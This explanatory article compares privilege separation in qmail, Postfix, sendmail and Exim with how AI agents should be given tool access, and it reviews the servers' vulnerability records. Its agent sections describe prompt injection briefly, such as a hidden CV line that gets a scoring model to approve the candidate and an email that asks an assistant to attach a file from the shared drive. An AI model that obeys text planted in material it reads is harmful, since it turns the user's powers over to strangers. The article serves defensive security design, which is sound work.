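# What privilege-separated mail servers teach about giving AI agents access to tools

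## Why compare an AI agent with a mail server?

Privilege separation means building software so that the part that handles input from strangers cannot itself use the program's more dangerous powers. Programmers developed it for mail servers and remote-login servers, and security researchers now propose it for AI agents, which are language models that operate other software on a user's behalf. Mail servers and AI agents are comparable because the same email can pass through both.

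Suppose a stranger writes to Maria, who handles orders at a small manufacturer, to ask about a late delivery. The company's mail server accepts the message over the internet and adds it to Maria's mailbox. Because it does this for every employee, it needs the power to write to all their mailboxes. The message is then read by Maria's AI assistant, which can send mail under her name and open files on the company's shared drive. Both programs have to process what the stranger wrote, and both have powers that the company would never give the stranger. If the message could steer either program, the stranger could in effect use that program's powers.

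### What a mail server does

A mail server, or mail transfer agent (MTA), moves email between machines. In *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0*, Bernstein (2007), who wrote the mail server qmail, lists an MTA's four jobs: receiving mail from local users, delivering that mail to other sites, receiving mail from other sites, and delivering mail to local users. Servers exchange messages using the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), a fixed sequence of short commands that name the sender and recipients and then send the text. Maria reads and answers her mail in a different program.

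Postfix, another widely used mail server, first removes a message's SMTP wrapping and makes some sanity checks. According to the architecture overview of Postfix, it then adds any missing headers (the lines at the top of a message, such as From), rewrites addresses into a standard form and saves the result as a single file in a queue. A delivery program can then pass the message to another server, add it to a mailbox or feed it to a command. The last option exists because Unix mail systems let users name a program to run on their incoming mail, for example to sort it.

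At nearly every stage, then, code has to interpret something the sender wrote. In an early security overview, Postfix's developers concluded that mail software must be written with great care even where it never talks to the network, because a stranger's text still reaches it inside the message.

### Accounts, root and processes

Mail servers of this kind run on Unix and related systems such as Linux. Unix uses accounts to keep users apart. Each account has a number, the user ID, and each file belongs to an account. Every running program also carries user IDs, which establish who owns it, according to the Linux manual's *credentials(7)* page. The system checks these IDs when determining what the program may do. An account need not belong to a person, and a mail server can have one or several of its own.

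On Unix, the root account bypasses all system protections, which makes it "the big prize for an attacker" (VanDevender, *Privilege in UNIX*, 2003). Mail servers still need root's powers to switch between users as they deliver each user's mail. According to Postfix's *UNPRIVILEGED README*, a few Postfix programs can still regain root privileges so that they can temporarily run as the user who owns the mailbox.

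On Unix, a program normally runs with the powers of whoever starts it, but a setuid program runs with the powers of the account that owns its file. If that account is root, the program is setuid root, and any user of the machine can start it and have it run with root's powers. Sendmail, by far the most popular mail server of the mid-1990s, used this to let users place messages in a queue they could not write to directly. This also let every user feed odd input to a program running as root. Postfix's developers called the introduction of setuid "the biggest mistake made in UNIX history", and Postfix has no setuid programs.

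A process is a running program, together with its user IDs and its own region of memory. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes a simple way to keep one process out of another's memory. The processor holds two numbers for the running process, a base and a bound. If the base is 200,000 and the bound is 50,000, the process may use only addresses 200,000 to 249,999. The hardware checks every read and write, and blocks any outside that range. The process cannot enlarge its own region, because only a supervisor program (today the kernel, the core of the operating system) may change the two numbers. Modern processors use more elaborate tables for the same purpose. In a mail server with several processes, a bug that lets an attacker overwrite one process's memory therefore doesn't let the attacker overwrite the memory of the others.

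That protection has limits. Root can reach every process, and processes that run under the same user ID may be able to take control of each other through ptrace, a Unix debugging facility. In a blog post on mail server design, fanf (2006) concluded that splitting a mail server into several processes is not enough if they share a user ID, because they are then all inside the same security boundary.

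### Agents, harnesses and prompt injection

A language model takes in text and produces text. On its own, it has no access to anyone's mailbox. An agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to reach a goal. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agentic computing in similar terms. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that builds its input, runs the tool calls and holds the credentials.

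Maria's assistant might work as follows. She asks it to summarise her new mail and reply to anything urgent. The harness combines the developer's standing instructions, a description of the available tools and Maria's request into one long text, and runs the model on it. The model outputs a call to the tool that fetches mail. A tool call is a short structured piece of text that names a tool and its inputs. Nothing has happened to the mailbox yet. The harness recognises the call, logs in with Maria's credentials, fetches the messages, appends them to the long text and runs the model again. The model may then output a call to the tool that sends mail, with a recipient and a body. The loop ends when the model produces an answer for Maria instead of another call.

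So the harness holds the powers, and the model's output determines how the harness uses them. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) treats agents as hybrids of language models and traditional software that inherit traditional software's security concerns. The powers can be considerable. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) considers a personal agent that has its user's credit card numbers and contacts and can send emails, make payments and change the calendar.

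Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that gets the agent to obey whoever wrote it instead of the user. David C (2025) gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. One candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it, and the model does. The stranger who writes to Maria could likewise add a paragraph asking her assistant to attach a price list from the shared drive to its reply. The stranger needs only Maria's email address to do this.

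The attack is possible because the harness joins instructions, the user's request and retrieved documents into a single stretch of text, as typical agents do (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026, *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*). The labels that mark who wrote each part are also text, so an outsider can imitate them. Bhattarai and Vu argue that the danger is greatest where an agent takes in untrusted input, can read private data and can act on the outside world. Maria's assistant does all three, and so does the mail server, which reads strangers' messages, handles everyone's correspondence and can write to mailboxes.

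### Four terms from computer security

Least privilege is the oldest of the terms. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". An accident or error then does less damage, and fewer programs need auditing if someone suspects that a privilege was misused. In a mail server, the program that sends messages to other sites needs only the network and those messages, so under this rule it gets no access to employees' mailboxes.

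The rule achieves little when one process does everything. A process that both listens to the internet and writes to every mailbox needs both powers, so neither can be taken away. Privilege separation avoids this by dividing the program into parts with different powers, so that the part handling untrusted input cannot itself use the powers of the others. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) develops a general method and applies it to OpenSSH, a program for remote login. One part keeps the privileges. The other parts run without them and send it requests for privileged operations, which it checks before carrying them out. In a mail server, the process that accepts connections from the internet would have no write access to mailboxes and would hand each message to a separate process that has it.

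Provos and colleagues warn that an attacker who has taken over the unprivileged part will next try the channel between the parts, so its design matters. If the unprivileged part needs a digital signature, for instance, it should be able to request the signature and never the secret key. (Saltzer and Schroeder have a principle with the confusingly similar name "separation of privilege". It means a lock that takes two keys, as on a bank's safe-deposit box.)

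Trusted code is code whose bugs could break the user's security requirements, whether or not anyone meant to trust it. Bernstein defines untrusted code as code that cannot violate those requirements no matter how badly it behaves. His example is the part of a mail server that extracts an address from a message's header. This code is trusted if it runs in a process that can write to every mailbox. But if it can read only that one message and output only one string, an attacker who took complete control of it could only choose the address it outputs, which the message's sender can do anyway. The code may still have as many bugs, but they no longer matter for security, at least if the user doesn't object to senders controlling that address.

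Code with few privileges can still be trusted code. The part of qmail that sends outgoing mail runs without root privileges, yet Bernstein counts it as trusted because an attacker who controlled it could steal and alter everything the company sends. He also counts programs for reading mail as trusted, because they handle messages from many senders at once and the operating system doesn't protect one message from another inside the same program.

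The last term, the confused deputy, means a program that is led to use its legitimate powers for someone who lacks them. It comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The operators had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so it could keep usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One user named the billing file to receive the debugging output, the compiler wrote over it, and the billing information was lost.

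Hardy argues that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the operators added the permission. From then on the compiler ran with "authority stemming from two sources", the user's and its own, and could not indicate which it was using for a given file. A mail server running as root would be a confused deputy in the same way if it appended a user's mail to any file the user named, including a colleague's mailbox.

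The definition carries over to agents fairly easily. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses a set R of pairs, each matching someone with a resource they may access. An agent that opens a resource is a confused deputy if R contains (agent, resource) but not (user, resource). The paper's example is an employee without access to the personnel database who asks an agent with access for everybody's salary. In that example the harness knows who is asking, whereas Maria's stranger never logs in and the request arrives inside the material the agent is reading. David C applies the term to this case too and regards language models as "inherently confusable", unlike classical deputies, which programmers can repair.

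### The corresponding parts

Comparing the two systems requires three more terms. The reader is the part of a divided system that processes untrusted input. The actor is the part that can use privileged tools or accounts. The interface is whatever may pass from the reader to the actor, such as a file, a message, a typed value (e.g. a date or number) or a summary.

| | Mail server | AI agent that handles email |
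|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | The stranger's SMTP commands, headers and message text | The stranger's message text and attachments, and any web pages the agent opens |
| Reader | The process that accepts and parses incoming mail | The model that takes in the message |
| Interface | A queue file or a message between processes | The text or values that go from the reading step to the acting step |
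| Actor | The delivery program that writes to mailboxes and runs users' commands | The model that chooses tool calls, with the harness that runs them |
| Powers at stake | Every user's mail, and root | Sending mail as the user, opening files, making payments |

In Maria's assistant as described, one model is both the reader and the actor, and the interface between the two roles is the long text that the harness keeps extending. A mail server without privilege separation has the same structure, with one program in both roles.

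The table is a hypothesis. Zhang and colleagues are confident that principles which have guided computer security for five decades will help with agents. Christodorescu and colleagues also favour applying these principles to agents, but see a serious obstacle because the trusted part of an agent includes a model whose behaviour is probabilistic. Mail servers can teach something here only if two conditions hold. The first is that privilege separation limited what attackers could do to qmail and Postfix, which can be checked against the servers' vulnerability records, since careful programming may have been the main protection. The second is that a model reading an email resembles a parser, the code that splits a message into its parts by fixed rules, closely enough for the same separation to help. Experiments with attacks on agents test this second condition.

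## How did qmail and Postfix divide what sendmail did in one program?

In the mid-1990s sendmail was a single large program, installed setuid root, that did nearly everything a mail server has to do. It listened for connections from other machines, parsed addresses, kept the queue, read users' forwarding files and ran the programs those files named. For the last step, adding a message to a mailbox, it called a small program, /bin/mail. *Postfix, past present and future* (Venema, 2009), a talk by Postfix's creator, includes a diagram showing both programs with root's powers.

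### Sendmail as one program

Eric Allman, who wrote sendmail, had considered dividing it. He writes in *Sendmail* that his first version, in 1980, only passed messages between existing mail programs and had neither a network connection nor a queue. When he began adding SMTP in November 1981, he first thought of a separate program with its own queue. But SMTP lets another machine check whether an address exists or who is on a mailing list, and the answer depends on the server's address tables. Allman also wanted sendmail to reject an unknown recipient while the sender was still connected, instead of accepting the message and returning it later. For outgoing mail, a separate program could report back only with an exit code, the single number a Unix program returns when it ends, which can't record which of several recipients got the message. The parts needed to exchange more than Unix programs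 could easily pass to each other, so Allman put them together.

Sendmail needed root's powers to open the network port for mail, read users' forwarding instructions and deliver to their mailboxes, but as a single program it had those powers during all its other work too. Allman calls this the biggest problem with the early versions. The operating system lets root do anything, so it could not catch sendmail's mistakes. In December 1995 Bernstein wrote that sendmail's design turned any minor bug in its 41,000 lines of code into a major security risk.

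A flaw discovered in 2003 shows what he meant. Mark Dowd of the security company ISS found it in the code that extracts addresses from a message's header, a job that needs no special powers. A specially written header could make this code write past the end of a buffer, the region of memory set aside for its input. According to ISS X-Force's *Remote Sendmail Header Processing Vulnerability* (2003), an attacker could become root by sending an email, without any specific knowledge of the target. All versions from 5.79 to 8.12.7 had the flaw. The release notes from Sendmail (2003) describe a short fix that drops overly long comments in sender and recipient headers.

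The attack was in the message itself, so a firewall or a different mail server at the company's border offered little protection. CERT/CC's *Remote Buffer Overflow in Sendmail* (2003) warns that a server without the flaw would pass the message to a vulnerable one inside the network. A successful attack also left nothing in the system log.

### Programs as addresses

Sendmail had a second weakness that did not depend on memory errors. It treated programs and files as kinds of address, because users could list them as destinations for their mail. It therefore had to track where every address came from, to prevent strangers from sending mail to arbitrary programs.

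The Morris worm got around this check. On 2 November 1988 this self-replicating program spread across the internet, and within hours it had infected hundreds or thousands of computers, according to *A Tour of the Worm* (Seeley, 1989). One of its ways in was a debugging option in sendmail. *The Internet Worm* (Spafford, 1989) explains that the option let testers give commands in place of a recipient, so that they could examine a distant mail system without logging in. The option was useful because sendmail was complicated to configure, and many vendors and administrators left it on. The worm connected as any mail server would, switched on debugging, named a command interpreter as the recipient and put the commands to run in the body of the message.

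Sendmail normally accepted a program as a recipient only from its own alias file or a user's forwarding file, according to *Sendmail Debug Mode*, an analysis from MIT. The debug option removed that restriction for incoming connections. The code worked as its programmers had written it, as did the compiler in Hardy's story of the confused deputy. Venema lists the impact of the hole as unprivileged access, so the worm did not get root this way, but it could run its own code on the machine, which was enough for it to spread.

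Sendmail's handling of forwarding files caused a less dramatic problem with a similar cause. Each user can keep a file called .forward that lists where their mail should go. Because sendmail ran as root, which can read every file, it had to work out what each user was allowed to do. According to Bernstein, it first checked whether the user was allowed to read .forward, because the user might have made it a link to somebody else's secret file. It then extracted the instructions and recorded which user was responsible for them, sometimes in a queue file for later. The operating system already checks who may read a file and tracks who is running what, but sendmail had its own code for this, with quite a few bugs. As a new Unix user, Bernstein set up his .forward to run a program that created a file for each message. Among thousands of these files, he found some that sendmail had created under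 somebody else's user ID.

Allman gives another reason such checks accumulated. One administrator had let every user write to the directory that holds the system's password file, and blamed sendmail when someone replaced the file. After incidents like this, sendmail's developers made it check the ownership and permissions of the files and directories it used. The checks were so strict that the developers had to provide a setting to turn them off, called DontBlameSendmail.

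### A message's path through qmail

Bernstein designed qmail in response to sendmail. *The qmail security guarantee* lists seven rules. Programs and files are not addresses. Setuid programs should do as little as possible, and so should programs that run as root. Separate functions belong in separate programs that do not trust each other. The other three rules are to avoid parsing, to keep things simple and to write code without bugs.

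Suppose Maria's company runs qmail, and another server connects to deliver the stranger's message about the late order. A general Unix tool called inetd listens on the network port and starts a program called **qmail-smtpd** for this connection, so qmail-smtpd never needs root's powers to open the port. It runs under its own account, qmaild. It reads the other server's SMTP commands and checks the domain in Maria's address against the company's list of domains it accepts mail for. If the domain is not on the list, qmail-smtpd rejects the recipient, unless the administrator has allowed the connecting machine to send mail through the server.

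The program that receives a message can't put it in the queue itself. According to *qmail queue and the qmail queue*, from a Packt book about qmail, messages can enter the queue only through qmail-queue, which has no other task. It is also qmail's only setuid program. Setuid programs are dangerous because the user who starts one controls its surroundings, including its open files, environment variables, timers and signals. Bernstein points out that this list varies between versions of Unix, which makes it very hard to write code that cleans up everything, so he gave qmail-queue as little to do as he could. It also doesn't run as root. In IndiMail, a mail server descended from qmail, it runs under an account called qmailq.

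IndiMail's *qmail-queue* manual page shows that the program reads the message from one channel and the envelope from another. The envelope contains the sender and recipients named in the SMTP commands, which can differ from those in the message's header. Because qmail-queue does not read recipients from the message, it can't treat anything a stranger writes there as a recipient.

qmail's *INTERNALS*, a design document that comes with the software, describes how the message enters the queue:

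1. qmail-queue creates a file in a temporary directory. The file system gives every file a unique number, and this becomes the number of the message, say 457.
2. It moves the file to mess/457 and writes the message into it.
3. It writes the envelope to a second file, intd/457.
4. It gives the second file an additional name, todo/457. At that instant the message is in the queue.

If the machine crashes before the fourth step, todo/457 doesn't exist, so qmail doesn't try to deliver a half-written message. It deletes the leftover files after 36 hours, when no process can still be writing them because qmail-queue stops itself after 24 hours. Once the message is queued, qmail-queue wakes the next program by writing a single byte to a pipe, which is a channel between processes. The byte contains no information about the message.

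**qmail-send** manages the queue under the account qmails. It reads todo/457 and decides for each recipient whether delivery is local or remote. Maria's domain is on its list of local domains, so it writes her address to local/457. It sends commands to one program for local deliveries and another for remote ones, and reads their reports, but doesn't deliver anything itself.

Packt explains that **qmail-lspawn**, the program for local deliveries, runs as root because it has to start a delivery program under the recipient's user ID. The command it receives contains a message number, a sender and a recipient, but not the account to use, so qmail-lspawn looks that up itself. In a step-by-step example from qmail, it first checks a table kept by the administrator. If the name isn't there, it checks that an account of that name exists, that the account's user ID is not zero (root's number) and that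 the user owns the home directory. If these checks pass, it starts the next program under that user's ID.

These checks limit what an attacker could do by taking over qmail-send. The attacker could request a delivery to any user, but anyone can do that by sending an email. The attacker could also tamper with messages in the queue. But qmail-lspawn would not run a delivery as root, even if qmail-send requested it. According to Bernstein, only qmail-lspawn and the program that starts qmail run as root. Neither writes files, and neither starts other programs as root.

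**qmail-local** delivers the message under Maria's own user ID. It looks in her home directory for a file named .qmail, which does the job of .forward. If the file names a program, qmail-local runs it as Maria. If there is no such file, it adds the message to her mailbox. The operating system enforces all the permissions, so qmail doesn't need to track which user was responsible for which instruction, as sendmail did. The only such check left guards against carelessness by making sure that other users can't write to her home directory or to .qmail. Anyone who can write files as Maria can also run programs as her, but they gain no permissions beyond hers. Bernstein says this design required one extra process for each delivery.

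When Maria replies, the message enters through qmail-inject instead of qmail-smtpd, then goes through qmail-queue and qmail-send as before. qmail-send passes it to qmail-rspawn, which starts qmail-remote to connect to the stranger's mail server. Both qmail-rspawn and qmail-remote run under a third account, qmailr. Bernstein describes qmail-smtpd, qmail-send and the two remote programs as three groups, each immune from attacks by the others, and says that no program outside these groups trusts their results.

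### The queue between receiving and delivering

This design requires every message to go through the queue. Sendmail instead tried to deliver a message as soon as it had accepted it, and used the queue only when the machine was busy or a delivery had failed. Bernstein attributes this to the queue's slowness. Sendmail typically checked its queue once every fifteen minutes to an hour, so users would have noticed the delay if all mail had gone through it. The single byte that wakes qmail-send removed this delay, so qmail didn't need a second, faster route.

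The queue also separates the program that receives mail from the program that delivers it. The two always run as separate processes and exchange only files in a known format. An earlier program called smap, part of a firewall product from the company TIS, had done something similar in front of sendmail. Venema credits smap with an "air gap" between receiving and delivering, and lists it among the main influences on Postfix.

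### Why qmail avoids parsing

A program that sends data to a parser has to write it as text and mark any characters the parser might misread, which programmers call quoting. Bernstein thinks this is "a recipe for disaster", because the quoting code and the parser both have bugs, and seldom the same ones. If an attacker chooses the data, many of those bugs become security holes.

One of his examples is a common way of deleting old files. The administrator runs one program that prints the names of the files and a second that reads the list and deletes them. The second program splits the list at every space or line break, but Unix allows both in file names. Both programs work as documented, but the list passed between them doesn't reliably show where one name ends and the next begins. A user can therefore create a file whose name splits into two, one of them the name of somebody else's file.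 If root runs the clean-up, the other person's file is deleted.

qmail's internal files therefore have a very simple format. Each item begins with one character that gives its type and ends with a zero byte, which can't appear inside an address or a file name. The programs also take no command-line options from each other. The harder work of parsing address lists and rewriting headers is all in qmail-inject, which runs with no more powers than the user who is sending the message. Bernstein made mistakes there as well. An early version of qmail-inject built the From line by copying in the name of the user's account, and according to Bernstein it did not check whether the name contained characters that needed quoting, such as parentheses.

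Mail from the network doesn't go through qmail-inject. It therefore avoids the kind of code that rewrites and extracts addresses from a stranger's header, which is where Dowd found sendmail's flaw. qmail doesn't need that code for incoming mail, because the envelope already contains the addresses required for delivery.

### A message's path through Postfix

Venema expected his own code to have bugs. Before he wrote Postfix, he had averaged about one per thousand lines, compared with ten to twenty in the industry generally. The first release of Postfix had about 30,000 lines, so even at his rate it would have contained around thirty bugs. The Postfix security overview concludes that such a complex system should not depend on any single mechanism for its safety, and describes several layers of defence.

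A process called master starts the other programs when there is work for them, limits how many of each can run and restarts any that fail. Only root can start the mail system. Because master is their parent, the programs do not inherit open files, signals or environment variables from a user's process. Inheriting these is what makes setuid programs so hard to write safely.

If Maria's company ran Postfix, the stranger's message would first reach **smtpd**, a process that runs under a low-privilege account named postfix. The administrator can also confine smtpd with chroot, a Unix function that makes one directory look like the entire file system, so smtpd can't open files outside it. Postfix's documentation describes chroot as a considerable hurdle for an attacker but no guarantee, even combined with low privileges. smtpd unwraps the message, runs the sanity checks, and passes the sender,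 recipients and text to another process.

That process, **cleanup**, also has low privileges. It completes the headers, has a helper rewrite the addresses, saves the message as a file in the incoming queue and notifies the queue manager. So Postfix, unlike qmail, parses and rewrites headers that strangers wrote, but in a process that can't write to mailboxes.

The **queue manager** decides which messages to deliver next. It opens only a limited number at a time, so that a flood of mail can't use up its memory, and keeps a separate queue for failed deliveries. To start a delivery, it sends a delivery program a request that covers one or more recipients. According to Postfix's architecture overview, two processes often exchange only a file name and a list of recipients, or a status report. The message text stays in its file until a delivery program reads it.

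Postfix delivers mail to other sites with **smtp**, which runs without special privileges and can also run under chroot. It looks up the destination's mail servers and tries them in order of preference. Postfix delivers Maria's message with **local**, one of its few programs with access to root's powers. The program needs them to act as Maria when it writes to her mailbox, reads her .forward file or runs a program named there.

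An attacker on the network can't directly reach Postfix's local delivery program and would have to break through several other programs first. Even then, a forged queue file would not be enough to make it run a command, because Postfix's queue files can't record that a message should go to a program or a file. The local delivery program decides that from Maria's current .forward file. Sendmail wrote such instructions into the queue, along with the name of the user responsible, and relied on them later. Postfix's programs treat everything in queue files and internal messages as "gossip", to use Postfix's term.

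Postfix does let a stranger's words get close to a command in one place. When it runs a program for a user, it filters some details that the sender provided and passes them to the program as environment variables. According to Postfix's documentation, earlier break-ins at websites showed that data from the network should never get near a shell, the Unix program that interprets commands, but filtering is the best Postfix can do here.

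### What each design gave up

The two designs put sendmail's jobs in similar places:

| Job | Sendmail before version 8.12 | qmail | Postfix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive mail from other sites | sendmail, as root | qmail-smtpd, as qmaild | smtpd, as postfix |
| Write it to the queue | sendmail, as root | qmail-queue, under its own account | cleanup, as postfix |
| Manage the queue | sendmail, as root | qmail-send, as qmails | queue manager, as postfix |
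| Send mail to other sites | sendmail, as root | qmail-remote, as qmailr | smtp, as postfix |
| Deliver to a local user | sendmail and /bin/mail, as root | qmail-lspawn as root, then qmail-local as the recipient | local, with root's powers, acting as the recipient |

qmail and Postfix differ most visibly in their use of accounts. Bernstein gave qmail's groups of programs different accounts, whereas most of Postfix shares one. As fanf argued, processes with the same user ID are inside the same security boundary, so Postfix's smtpd is less strongly separated from its queue manager than qmail-smtpd is from qmail-send. Postfix's local delivery program doesn't have this weakness, because it has different privileges from the rest of Postfix.

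Postfix also reuses its processes, which stay in memory and handle several jobs before they exit. They can call on each other in any order, e.g. to rewrite an address. According to Postfix's documentation, qmail is a rigid hierarchy of programs that run in a fixed order and are discarded after use, which insulates them better than one big program but takes time to start them. Reusing processes saves that time but weakens security, since an attacker who takes over a process that serves one sender after another could interfere with the next sender's message. qmail's fresh processes don't remove this danger entirely, because all copies of qmail-smtpd run under the same account.

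Bernstein gave up compatibility with sendmail. Users of qmail had to replace .forward with .qmail, and administrators had to learn a different way of setting up mailing lists. Postfix was meant to replace sendmail on existing machines, so it reads sendmail's alias and .forward files and has a command that behaves like sendmail's. This compatibility requires more parsing code, but an administrator can leave out the parts a machine doesn't need. For example, a firewall that only passes mail on can run without the local delivery program, so an attacker can't exploit that program there.

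qmail also gave up the early rejection that had persuaded Allman to put SMTP into sendmail. In the example from qmail, qmail-smtpd checks only the domain of the address. No program checks whether the user exists until qmail-lspawn does so, and by then qmail has accepted the message. If there is no such user, it has to send a failure notice to whatever sender the envelope names. Spammers forge that name, so the notice goes to an innocent person. Allman complains that mail servers written after sendmail often got this wrong and made the problem worse.

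Postfix later added a way for smtpd to check whether an address is deliverable before accepting mail, without giving smtpd more privileges. According to the Postfix architecture overview, smtpd can query a separate process. If that process has no stored result for the address, it queues a test message and waits for the delivery program's report. smtpd receives only the result for that address and gets no access to the accounts.

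Mail from the machine's own users was a problem for both designs, because sendmail had relied on setuid to let them add to the queue. Bernstein accepted one small setuid program. Venema at first wanted none, and let every user write files to a directory called maildrop. The annoyances listed in Postfix's documentation were that a user could fill the directory with garbage, make Postfix deliver another user's message several times, or link somebody else's file into the directory in the hope that Postfix would mail it. The last trick would rarely work, because fewer than one in 10¹² ordinary files would pass for a Postfix queue file. Sites that objected could close the directory and use a small set-group-ID program, which runs with the extra permissions of a group instead of a user. In the later Postfix overview, a privileged program called postdrop does this job as a standard part of the system.

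### Sendmail's own division

Sendmail's developers adopted a similar solution in version 8.12. Sendmail's *SECURITY*, a guide that comes with the software, lists four reasons why sendmail needed root: to open the network port, to call the program that delivers to mailboxes, to read .forward files and to write users' messages to the queue. Only the fourth requires a program that runs with more permissions than the user who starts it, and a group's permissions are enough for that. A background process that root starts at boot can do the other three.

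From sendmail 8.12 on, the same program file runs both as a background process and as the command that users run to send mail. When a user sends a message, the command runs with the permissions of a group called smmsp. It connects to the background process and hands over the message by SMTP, as another mail server would. If it can't connect, it leaves the message in a separate queue that the group can write to. The main queue belongs to root, and other accounts can't open it. Administrators who want a stronger division can install two different program files and leave unneeded features out of the one that users run.

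After the change, ordinary users could no longer list the messages in the main queue. A command that tests where an address leads could give them misleading results, because it no longer had permission to read other people's .forward files. FreeBSD's *Sendmail Processes* (2002) adds that a background process now has to run even on machines that accept no mail from outside, because otherwise nothing would take the users' messages.

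Sendmail's developers called the end of setuid root the most important new feature of 8.12. The change protected the machine from its own users but did much less against remote attackers, because the background process still read mail from the network as root by default. Dowd's flaw also affected 8.12 through 8.12.7, and the attacker still typically got root. CERT/CC advised administrators who could not install the fix immediately to set the RunAsUser option, which runs the background process under a less powerful account. Sendmail also recommended the option but did not make it the default. RunAsUser restricts some functions, and delivery to traditional mailboxes then requires a setuid-root program.

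Later versions of sendmail can give up root's powers before they process a connection. When sendmail's developers added an interface for spam and virus filters, they made the filters run as separate processes. Allman explains that a filter inside sendmail could have read every other message sendmail was handling, even if sendmail had not been running as root.

If Allman were designing sendmail today, he would keep the queue in the main program and move SMTP receiving and sending into other processes. The receiving side needs no root powers once it has an open port. The sending side is harder because it may need private keys for encryption and for signing messages. An account that can read those keys has special privileges even if it isn't root, and Allman thinks it should not communicate directly with other sites.

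## What do the vulnerability records of the mail servers show?

Sendmail has a much longer list of published flaws than qmail, but the flaws on such lists vary widely in severity. One may let a stranger become root, while another lets a user crash a process that the server then restarts. The length of a list also depends on how many people looked for flaws. Comparing which account an attacker controlled in the worst known cases is more useful, because Bernstein and Venema designed their servers to change that.

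The table also includes Exim, another widely used mail server that, like sendmail, is largely a single program. CVE numbers identify entries in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. "Possibly" means someone found a way to corrupt the server's memory, which might lead to a complete attack.

| Server | Structure | Most serious flaws | Account the attacker controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sendmail | One program, setuid root before version 8.12; the process facing the network still ran as root by default afterwards | Several in 1995 and 1996; header parsing (March 2003); emergency release (March 2006) | Root |
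| Exim | One program, normally setuid root | CVE-2019-10149 (June 2019); 21 flaws published together (May 2021); CVE-2026-45185 (May 2026); CVE-2026-137702 (November 2026) | Root in 2019 and 2021; Exim's own account in May 2026; possibly root in November 2026 |
| qmail | Several programs under separate accounts | CVE-2005-1513 (reported in May 2005, exploited in May 2020) | Any user except root and a few system users |
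| Postfix | Several programs, most of which share one low-privilege account | CVE-2011-1720 (May 2011); a flaw in the logging process (July 2026) | Possibly the postfix account |

An attacker who takes over an account other than root can still do serious harm. Exim's account and the postfix account can both access messages waiting in the queue, and an attacker who can become any of qmail's users can read everyone's mailbox. At Maria's company, keeping the attacker from reaching root would protect the rest of the machine, but perhaps not the mail.

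### Sendmail's record

Bernstein counted fourteen sendmail security holes announced in 1996 and 1997 before he stopped counting. stack.watch's *Sendmail Ericallman Sendmail*, a collection of vulnerability records, includes two from the mid-1990s that gave attackers root access. In the first, from August 1995, an attacker combined an invalid recipient with an improper sender address, and sendmail returned the undeliverable message to a program because it treated programs as addresses. The second, from October 1996, was a buffer overflow in the code for MIME, the format that lets email carry attachments. A less serious flaw from December 1996 let a local user gain a group's permissions through a .forward file.

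Announcements became rarer after that, but the flaws remained severe. The flaw Dowd found in 2003 gave attackers root access. When Bernstein looked again in 2007, the latest emergency release he found was version 8.13.6, from March 2006. It fixed a flaw that let a remote attacker run code without logging in. The code ran with the privileges of the sendmail process, which still ran as root by default.

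Nobody seems to have published an AI-assisted audit of sendmail in 2026 comparable to those of Postfix, so sendmail's fewer recent vulnerability reports are weak evidence that its remaining code is sound.

### Exim, still largely one program

According to Exim's manual, the program file is normally setuid root, so Exim starts with root's powers, though it doesn't keep them throughout. A process that has given up root can't get it back, so Exim starts a new copy of itself for the delivery, according to an exchange on the developers' mailing list (Fowler, 2010, *What user should ${run...} in config file run*). The new copy has root's powers again because the file is setuid.

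Fowler doubted that a single program should be responsible for everything. *MUAs that run sendmail/exim to send emails* (Hacker, 2010) quotes David Woodhouse's reply that many other mail servers give root's powers only to the program that delivers mail. Exim's structure limits what an attacker gains from a bug in the receiving stage, but anyone on the machine can start the setuid program, including an attacker who has just taken over the less privileged copy. In one case, which *CVE-2016-1531 exim* (Mariš, 2016) records, this let a local user become root where Exim was setuid root and its configuration used the perl_startup option.

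The most damaging known flaw is CVE-2019-10149, which the security company Qualys published in June 2019. Exim's configuration language can run commands, and versions 4.87 to 4.91 could process part of a recipient's address as if it were written in that language, so a sender could put a command in an address and have Exim run it as root. Attackers began using the flaw within days. In May 2020, the US National Security Agency warned that Sandworm, a hacking group in Russia's military intelligence service, had been exploiting it since at least August 2019. Qualys published 21 more flaws in May 2021, ten of which attackers could reach over the network. By combining several, Qualys could run code on a server without logging in and then become root.

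CVE-2026-45185 is a use-after-free in Exim, a bug in which a program continues to use memory it has already released. According to Exim (2026), a client could trigger it by closing the encryption partway through sending a message. The flaw affected versions 4.97 to 4.99.2 if they used the GnuTLS encryption library. Federico Kirschbaum of the security company XBOW reported it on 1 May 2026, and Exim's maintainers released a fix on 12 May. *Dead.Letter (CVE-2026-45185) How XBOW found an unauthenticated RCE on Exim* (Kirschbaum and Luksenberg, 2026) describes how XBOW tested, between the report and the fix, how far human and automated exploit development could go.

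According to Tech Jacks Solutions' *SCC-CVE-2026-0172* (2026), a successful attacker would run code under Exim's own account, typically called Debian-exim. That is a better outcome than in 2019, and it suggests that giving up root while receiving mail helps. The protection isn't firm, though, because an earlier demonstration on Debian went from this account to root by starting Exim's setuid program.

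Exim's maintainers fixed further flaws later in the year. One, announced in July, had existed since 2013. It let a local user with a .forward file run commands as another user, but only in an unusual configuration where Exim ran a fixed command with special privileges. In its advisory, Exim (2026) credits "the unnamed and uncredited authors whose works were ingested as the training corpus", which suggests that a language model found the flaw. Version 4.100.1 fixed four more in September. The two most serious required the attacker to control a proxy, a machine that relays connections to the server, according to *Exim opravuje čtyři zranitelnosti*, a report from CESNET, the operator of the Czech academic network.

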